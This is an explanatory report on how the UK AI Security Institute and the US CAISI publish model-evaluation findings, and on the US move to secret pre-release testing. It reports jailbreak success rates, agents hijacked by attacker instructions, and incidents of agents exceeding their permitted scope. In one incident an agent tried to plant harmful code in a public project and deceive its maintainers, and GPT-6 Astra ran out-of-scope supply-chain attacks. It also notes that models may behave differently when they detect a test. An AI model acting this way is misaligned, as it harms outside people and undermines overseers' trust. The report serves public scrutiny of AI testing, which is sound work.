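# What government AI evaluators should publish, in how much detail and when

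## What do government AI evaluators find out, and who could be told?

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models, mainly to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm and whether its protections work. The private companies that build the models, called developers, often let the evaluator test one before its release, in what is called a pre-deployment evaluation. The findings from each test include a score, a judgement in words and sometimes a specific fault. Someone then has to decide who is told about them, in how much detail and how soon.

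### The British and American institutes

Britain's evaluator is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it has had its present name since February 2025. Its staff test whether models could assist with chemical and biological misuse or cyber-attacks, whether they can manipulate people's beliefs, and how they behave when acting with little supervision.

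The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name in 2025, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It got its current name because an executive order now requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. Its earlier agreements and assessments use the name CAISI.

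NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, and assessing foreign systems, including searching for hidden backdoors. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre received only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and had no permanent head.

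Neither body licenses models. The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it "is not a regulator", does not aim to designate any system as safe, and is not responsible for a developer's decision to release. NIST lists no licensing power among the American centre's duties. Other parts of a government may have stronger powers. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* mentions that the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. But the evaluators can only find things out and tell people, so the effect of a finding depends on who learns of it and what they do.

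### Four kinds of test

A harmless example makes the tests easier to compare. Suppose a newspaper runs a weekly crossword with a cash prize, and a developer has trained an imaginary model, Larch, to refuse to help with the puzzle until the competition closes. Cheating at the crossword stands in for the harms that evaluators worry about.

The quickest test is a fixed list of questions. A second model marks the answers against a scheme that subject experts wrote, and human marks are used to check its marking. The finding is a score, such as Larch solving 160 of 200 old crossword clues when the developer's previous model solved 90. In a real case from its first months, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the accuracy of a series of models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such scores show change well, but they are weak evidence of danger,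 because answering test questions is very different from using the answers to do harm. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against strong claims from automated tests alone.

In expert probing, or "red teaming", a skilled person tests what the model can do and tries to break its safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop it from helping with harmful requests. The tester may work through a prepared scenario or start from a broad goal and improvise. This usually reveals a particular weakness. For example, a crossword enthusiast might spend an afternoon with Larch and get the whole solution by claiming to work for the newspaper. These findings are the most vivid, but the work is expensive, so AISI usually tries each scenario only once. A single success proves that the safeguard can fail but doesn't show how often it does.

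In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and has to work through the steps by itself. Larch gets an account on the newspaper's site and an instruction to enter the competition. It solves the puzzle and submits a valid entry in 3 runs out of 10. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a real finding of this kind from December 2026. Two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had planted no way in, while an older model failed every time. AISI attached many caveats, including that it had tested the models with their safeguards off, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. A reader who gets only the headline result, without these caveats, will have a rather different impression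 of what AISI found.

A pass or fail result can also hide how the model got there. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked a flight, for example, would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Human uplift studies measure how much a model improves people's success at a harmful task over what other tools would allow. Suppose sixty beginners attempt the same crossword, half with a search engine and half with a search engine and an unrestricted copy of Larch. If the first group solves 12 clues on average and the second solves 19, the uplift is seven clues. These studies come closest to showing what a government wants to know, which is whether the model makes a difference, but they are slow. Evaluators also cannot ethically ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, so they have to choose a safe substitute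 task and infer from it how much the model would help with the dangerous one. In its early work, the AI Safety Institute found that web search and language models often gave users much the same information. It also found that models could sometimes coach users in a way that search could not, and that models' frequent errors might even leave novices worse off.

How reliable any finding is depends partly on how much time the evaluators spent. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s pilot scheme began with automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and moved on to several weeks of expert work only if the earlier results looked worrying. Failing to find an ability is also weak evidence that a model lacks it. AISI concedes that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out every ability that a determined attacker might.

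What an evaluator finds also depends on which version of the model it had. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST acknowledges, because the aim is to learn what the model can do at all. A member of the public may not be able to get the same results from the released product. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* carried OpenAI's reply to the December result, which was that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model went on sale with stricter protections.

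### Five levels of detail

Suppose that after the enthusiast's success with Larch, the evaluator runs a proper series of attempts. It could report its finding at any of the five levels of detail below, each of which would normally include the ones before it.

1. That a test took place. "We tested Larch in March, before its release."
2. A conclusion in words. "People with no special skill can get round Larch's crossword safeguard."
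3. Summary scores. "Larch gave away the solution in 46 of 60 attempts. The developer's previous model did so in 9 of 60."
4. Methods and kinds of task. "Three testers made 20 attempts each, using ten past puzzles. We counted an attempt as successful if Larch supplied at least half the answers. Most successes came when the tester claimed a job at the newspaper."
5. The tasks, prompts and transcripts themselves. The evaluator releases the ten puzzles, all 60 conversations and the marking sheet. One request reads: "I set Saturday's puzzle and I need to check my solutions before we print."

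A newspaper reader learns almost nothing from the bare fact of a test, though the developer's competitors may be interested to learn that a model is on its way. Most people can act on a conclusion stated in words, but they have to take it on trust. Scores let readers compare models. An outside researcher needs the methods to judge whether 46 out of 60 means anything, and the transcripts to repeat the work exactly. A cheat who would rather copy a working request than think of one also needs the transcripts. Which details would help someone misuse a model on a dangerous subject is a separate question, and the most helpful ones do not always come last in the list. In this example, a cheat gets most of what he needs from the remark about a job at the newspaper, which appears one level before the transcripts.

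The most detailed releases also make the test less useful. Once the puzzles are public, a developer can train its next model on them, and a good score is then weak evidence of the model's ability. Partly for this reason, the AI Safety Institute announced in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish a selection of results.

### Who could be told

The narrowest option is to tell only the developer, who can fix the fault. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its findings to the developer before a model's release where time allows. But it was still working out how to disclose findings that touch on national security, since explaining them may reveal information that a government does not want a company to have.

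Evaluators could also tell other parts of their own government, including ministers. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the federal government who give feedback on its evaluations, and some of CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, helped review the design of the simulated network. The AI Security Institute (2026) briefed the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter of 29 November. The letter was published the next day at his request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Without that request, it might have stayed private.

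Evaluators could also tell allied governments. AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and began joint testing with it, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. But an ally may have its own interests in a finding. One of the American centre's listed duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and a foreign regulator might use a finding about an American model.

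Besides governments, evaluators could tell defenders, the people who could protect something if they had warning. Defenders need very different amounts of detail. If a test turns up an unknown flaw in a widely used program, the volunteers or company staff who maintain it need the exact flaw, but few others do. An ordinary organisation needs much less. When AISI released its December result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take services off the internet unless they needed to be there, to fix known weaknesses within hours and to retire old systems that nobody can monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* sets out the full list. A company could follow all of this advice without knowing how the models had got in.

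The last audience is the public, which includes customers, voters, journalists, investors and rival developers, as well as anyone looking for a way to misuse the model. An evaluator that publishes information makes it available to all of them and cannot take it back.

Publication is therefore one of several options, which an evaluator can combine. With Larch, it could give the developer all 60 conversations on the day the test ends, tell the newspaper which pretext works so that the crossword editor can change the rules, and give the public a two-sentence conclusion a month later. It could also tell only the developer, in which case nobody else would know that the test had found anything.

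### Four interests

The obvious reason to tell the public as well as the developer is accountability. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. An AI evaluator that cannot set binding standards has to rely on publicity, which may sway a developer that would ignore a private letter. Publishing also lets voters see what the evaluator is doing. The comparison with car safety is imperfect because some AI findings, unlike crash-test footage, could help someone cause harm.

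The second interest is preventing misuse. If evaluators report a broken safeguard before the developer has fixed it, people who want to misuse the model may read the report. They may also learn which model to try from a report of a dangerous ability.

Developers also have a claim to keep commercial information confidential. A pre-deployment evaluation reveals that a model exists and how good it is, and AISI asks for further information, including the results of the company's internal tests and its plans for safeguards. Much of this would be valuable to competitors. Only named staff at AISI know about each exercise, and AISI gives code names to the companies and the individual tests.

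The fourth interest is the evaluator's own future access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. To test a model well, AISI needs a version that does not refuse requests, the means to switch safeguards off, and regular conversations with the developer's engineers. A company that regretted cooperating could cut back on any of these without formally ending its cooperation.

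AISI's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from AISI until American agencies had examined them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not supply its Claude Mythos 5.1, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned. The stated reason was the security of American systems, and none of these accounts connects the request with anything AISI had published. The episode is good evidence that an evaluator can lose access, but not that publishing candidly causes the loss.

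In the crossword case, the developer wants the findings kept private at least until it has repaired Larch. The newspaper wants to know now, because next Saturday's prize is at stake and readers who entered honestly might fairly ask whether last month's winner had help. The evaluator wants to test Larch's successor and needs the developer's permission.

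## What has Britain's AI Security Institute published and held back?

In a statement on 9 February 2024, three months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) promised to publish a selection of its results and keep its methods confidential. It also set restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It did not say who would choose the results, how soon they would appear, or whether readers would be told that something was missing. "Sensitive" is also a very broad word. These terms would allow AISI to publish nearly everything or nearly nothing, so its releases are a better guide to its practice.

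The statement came with some early findings. Working with the company Faculty AI, AISI's researchers broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. AISI named no models in the findings, so the public could not tell whose safeguards were weak.

### Colour names in May 2024

The institute published its first full set of scores on 20 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. AISI (2024) tested five language models that were already available to the public and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Most answered more than 600 privately written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as human experts. The best solved over half of a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students but struggled with puzzles for university students.

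The safeguard results were worse. Green complied with up to 28% of a private set of harmful questions when nobody had tried to trick it. When AISI used simple attacks and gave each model five tries at every question, all four models in this part of the exercise complied at least once with almost all of them.

AISI described its methods in considerable detail, including the kinds of task, the tools the models had and the number of attempts. It also reported a weakness in its marking: the automated marker and the human experts often disagreed about which answers were partly correct. But it described the attacks only in outline, did not publish the private questions and said the published results were a subset. Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model.

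Hiding the models' names made all this detail much less useful. An outside researcher could have run the 95 hacking puzzles that were already public, but would not have known which models to test. A business that wanted to avoid Green could not tell which chatbot it was. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders also did not know whether AISI had tested the latest versions. The results were more useful to a legislator, who could see that several major developers had the same problem.

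By this time, AISI had also tested a model before its release, but those results stayed private. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same day, says only that AISI will share more about pre-deployment testing "in due course".

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. They said it could not release all of its results "since they often contain sensitive material".

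Six days later, on 19 November, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December. AISI lists both as pre-deployment evaluations, but Anthropic had released its model on 22 October, four weeks before the report, and OpenAI had released o1 on 5 December, 13 days before its report.

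AISI was willing to publish unwelcome findings about a named company. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and altering DNA and protein sequences when it had specialist software. In most cases, testers defeated its safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules) that were already public, which probably made the finding about safeguards easier to release.

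These two reports covered a small part of the work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed published evaluations, although AISI had tested 22 anonymised models in 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and carry out illicit tasks. All 22 were vulnerable. Because AISI publishes only a selection, the lack of a report on a model doesn't mean the model is safe. AISI may never have tested it, or may have found something it considered too sensitive to release.

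### The Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of tests. DSIT's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, lists the main numbers. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

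None of these headline findings is about a named model. DSIT, the department that AISI belongs to, added that protection "still varies across companies" but didn't say which companies did well. Ministers can use the overall trend, but customers would rather have those names. Three weeks earlier, however, AISI had posted a study of how three named Claude models, one of them in a pre-release version, behaved in tests for misalignment (acting against their users' or developers' intentions).

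Collecting results into an occasional report also meant that some went out of date. According to the December announcement, the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two newer models then substantially exceeded even that trend. DSIT said the Trends Report would become a regular publication, but a yearly edition would have been too slow to keep this estimate current.

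### Named models in 2026

In 2026 AISI started to publish scores for named models soon after their release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI's news feed dates its evaluation to 13 April.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is much more specific than the Trends Report's headlines. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in that simulation's ordinary computer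 systems, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with the industrial ones.

The post also gives the limit on how much text the model could process in each attempt, warns that the simulated network had no active defenders, and cites a paper that describes the network in more detail. It doesn't include prompts or transcripts. A few weeks later, AISI published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes it as the second model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish.

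AISI took longer over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's abilities and risks, on 3 September, and AISI's post followed on 28 September. AISI had tested the model before its release, in a simulation with the filters against hacking switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the main result was that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the test's permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI considered the main limitation to be that the model might have noticed the simulation and behaved differently.

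The problem was public before AISI published its numbers. Gooding had written earlier in September, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that independent tests showed the model exceeding its permitted scope. AISI's post added the rate, the comparison with older models and the caveats.

AISI published its newest results, on the simulated network that two OpenAI models took over, on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. AISI also published a technical report with costs and times. Help Net Security reported that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According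 to TRT Haber, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when the results came out.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes a post in which AISI says it believes the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". AISI probably meant that the models could do better than they did in its tests, since it had also said that bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. But the remark could also mean that AISI had found something worse and kept it back. Readers could tell which it meant if AISI always stated when it had left out a finding.

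The table sets out the main releases, using the five levels of detail from the crossword example.

| What AISI tested | Date of publication | Did AISI name the model? | Level of detail reached | Delay | What AISI said it held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five public models | 20 May 2024 | No, it used colours | Methods and kinds of task | Three to seven weeks after the tests | Names, private questions and some results |
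| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 19 November 2024 | Yes | Methods and kinds of task | Four weeks after release | General notice about sensitive material |
| o1 | 18 December 2024 | Yes | Methods and kinds of task | 13 days after release | General notice about sensitive material |
| Models from two years of tests | December 2025 | Not in the headline findings | Summary scores in the headline findings | Up to two years after the tests | Nothing specific in the announcement |
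| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 April 2026 | Yes | Methods and kinds of task | Six days after announcement | Nothing specific |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Yes | Methods and kinds of task | 25 days after release began | Nothing specific in press accounts |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | 1 December 2026 | Yes | Methods and kinds of task | About two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release | Nothing specific in press accounts |

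### AISI's report on its own failure

In summer 2026 AISI published an account of its own mistake. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents took actions on the live internet that affected real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the test within about an hour. Cyber Daily dates the report to 4 August, a week after the discovery.

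AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

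Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. Readers can calculate this rate only because AISI published the number of runs for each of the two models along with the totals. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

AISI was also fairly frank about its own part. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters. Some of the task instructions were faulty, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go outside the task to succeed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It still didn't know how far the agents understood that their actions were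 real.

Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the website where the agents had been active, what had happened and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved. It also contacted other affected parties. It promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and better checks on its tasks, and said it intended to have METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carry out an independent review.

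AISI called the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". Willison (2026), who writes a software blog, put it more bluntly, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Both descriptions are fair, and AISI had published enough for readers to see why.

The case shows that a government evaluator can publish a detailed account of its own failure within a week. It is weaker evidence that AISI would always do so, because this failure would have been hard to hide. GitHub and a member of the public had seen parts of it, both developers knew about it, and OpenAI published its own description of what its model had done. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed similar incidents of their own in July, which made it more awkward for AISI to stay silent.

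On 1 October, about eight weeks after the first report, AISI posted an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. As of 25 November, AISI's list of posts had no entry for METR's review.

### Publishing with other institutes

AISI also publishes work with its foreign counterparts. On 17 July 2025 it posted an account of a joint exercise in which several countries' institutes tested AI agents. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. AISI presented the exercise as a way to improve methods for testing agents, whereas the reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were about the models themselves.

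A report on methods is easier for several governments to agree on, because it doesn't make any country's companies look bad. It helps other evaluators, but it's little use to someone deciding whether a particular product is safe to buy. Joint work can also assess specific models. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it, so the two institutes did not need its developer's permission to test it.

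### Is there a written policy?

AISI does not seem to have published any policy on releasing its findings since the February 2024 statement. Neither its list of posts, as of 25 November 2026, nor its separate research list includes anything titled as a publication policy, and press accounts of the December results don't mention one. AISI may well have internal rules. In May 2024 it mentioned scrutiny by its research directors and government experts, and said it was setting up an external panel to review future publications. But it did not explain who would make the final decision.

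AISI's practice has also moved away from its 2024 statement, particularly on methods. The statement described these as confidential, but AISI has since released Inspect, its software for running tests, and dozens of ready-made evaluations. In February 2026 it published a study of a new automated technique for breaking the best-defended models. It still keeps some of its test questions private. Outsiders have to infer its current policy from these releases, which suggest that it shares its general methods and protects particular tests.

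AISI belongs to an international network of government institutes, which has produced the nearest thing to a shared policy. One of the network's documents, NAAIMES (2026), explains how to choose, run and debug tests. In a related series, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's industry department (ISED), deals directly with publication. ISED argues that "the default posture should be to maximize transparency". It says evaluators should at least state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. They should withhold dangerous material, attack details that would help someone misuse a model, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. ISED also advises evaluators to give different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments, and to developers.

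AISI's 2026 posts already do much of this, but ISED's advice would improve how they report uncertainty. ISED recommends that almost all evaluations include a confidence interval, the range within which the score would probably fall if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions. AISI gave no interval when it reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By a standard calculation, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%.

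The Canadian advice is not binding on AISI. Like the 2024 statement, it sets no deadline for publishing a finding and does not specify who should decide when the evaluator, the developer and the rest of the government disagree.

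## What has the United States published, and what does it now keep secret?

The American centre has published more about Chinese models than about American ones. Its joint reports with AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out in the last weeks of 2024, and it doesn't appear to have published a report devoted to an American model since. By the end of July 2026 it had released five reports on Chinese models. The White House has written a framework for testing the most capable American models before release and kept it confidential.

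### What the reports on Chinese models contain

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to study the most advanced Chinese models and publish its evaluations. NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). DeepSeek did worst on security. When testers used a common jailbreak, its most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

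Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests don't support such a broad claim, since the only foreign developer they covered was DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

Later reports were more restrained. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, describes Moonshot AI's model as the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. CAISI also measured censorship and found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, and with 7% when they were in English.

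NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, is particularly useful because it checks a developer's own claims. Judging by DeepSeek's figures, its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. Some of CAISI's test questions weren't public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model on them. CAISI had also committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which a government trying to put customers off would be unlikely to invent.

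These reports reach the level of methods and kinds of task on the scale of detail from the crossword example. The V4 Pro report gives the computing hardware, the limits on how much text a model could process, the statistical formula behind the overall score and its margin of error. It explains what CAISI's private software test measures but omits the questions.

### Were American models treated alike?

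NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That figure probably excludes Chinese models, which CAISI could test without an agreement, because the announcement refers to "such evaluations" right after a sentence about CAISI's agreements with developers. In early June 2026, NIST's online list of CAISI's work had only two entries that look like assessments of American models, the joint reports from 2024. If the figure does exclude Chinese models, CAISI had published a report on fewer than one in twenty of its evaluations of American models. If it includes them, the three reports on Chinese models also count, and the published share rises to about one in eight. The share of models could be higher, since several evaluations may have been of the same model.

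CAISI has some good reasons to treat Chinese and American models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking are open-weight models, so CAISI had no confidential access to protect. It was also instructed to publish on Chinese models, and its agreements with American developers may limit what it can say about their models.

But these reasons don't explain why CAISI has published so little about American models after their release. It already tests the released models because it needs their scores for comparison. A customer who wants CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 has to look in a table about DeepSeek. The headline safeguard result in the first DeepSeek report combines the American models into one figure, so it doesn't help a customer choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

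### The announcement, the order and the halt

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters checked the government website and reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that by the following Monday the announcement had disappeared and the link led to an error message. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report from June, White House officials had told CAISI to take it down. The removal is well established, but the instruction is less certain because the Journal attributed it to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

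President Trump was also considering an executive order on AI and cybersecurity at the time. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he called off the signing of an early version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies then had to write a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government early access to such a model.

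The government gets up to 30 days to examine a model before "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model before the public does so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The section does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also promises developers confidentiality, including nondisclosure requirements and protection for intellectual property, in a passage quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026).

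About a week later, the Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. This report also relied on unnamed sources. In its reply, the White House praised Cairncross and described a joint effort by many agencies, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

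The halt may have had little to do with dangerous information. According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power. One possible reason is that the alternative was review by security agencies, and analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about those agencies delaying a release.

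CAISI then published two more reports in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and dated 8 July, but it gives the Chinese developer's market value on 17 July, so it must have come out on or after that day. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before it was due to become available for download. Either the halt was short or it had exceptions. An exception for Chinese models would fit the Action Plan's instruction to publish, but no official seems to have explained it.

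All five reports on Chinese models contain hacking results for American models too.

| Chinese model | Published | Result in one hacking test | American model in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Lowest relative scores were in hacking and software | Best model solved over 20% more tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | 50.5% | Claude Opus 4, 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | 32% (partly estimated) | GPT-5.5, 71% |
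| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 21.4% | Claude Mythos Preview, 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | 17 of 32 steps on average | Most capable models, 28.5 steps on average |

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives scores, each with a margin of error, for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off. CAISI presumably had the developers' help to test them this way, and it was still able to publish the scores.

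It also published unwelcome findings about the Chinese models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack. Kimi K3 completed the full attack on AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems if someone gave it initial access.

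### The confidential framework

The White House finished its testing framework by the beginning of August, and CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still confidential. Neither the government nor the developers had to publish the results of a review or say that one had taken place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive", which does not reveal what the government found.

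Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* presents a critique by Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Drawing on a report by Axios, he says the public would not learn the criteria, the companies involved, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any decision.

According to Semafor, Politico's unnamed sources said the vetting would cover only American developers' best models. If they were right, the government planned to test the leading American models in secret, while its reports on Chinese models remained on a public website.

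### The argument about secrecy

The White House has said little in defence of the secrecy, though others have made the case for it more fully. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence, and officials did not answer CBS News's repeated questions about the framework.

A columnist at Semafor argued that the reviews would give the government early knowledge of new hacking abilities, and that it would want to keep this knowledge private for both attack and defence. For example, if a test showed that a new model could break into a common type of office router, officials would have good reason to protect government networks before publishing the result.

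Londoño accepts that evaluators should withhold anything that could help someone carry out a cyber-attack. But he says they can do this with specific restrictions, without hiding the whole process. CAISI's July reports partly support him, because they show that the government considers some hacking scores safe enough to publish. Those scores mostly came from public benchmarks, however. The new classified tests may use weaknesses in real systems, and their results could be much more sensitive.

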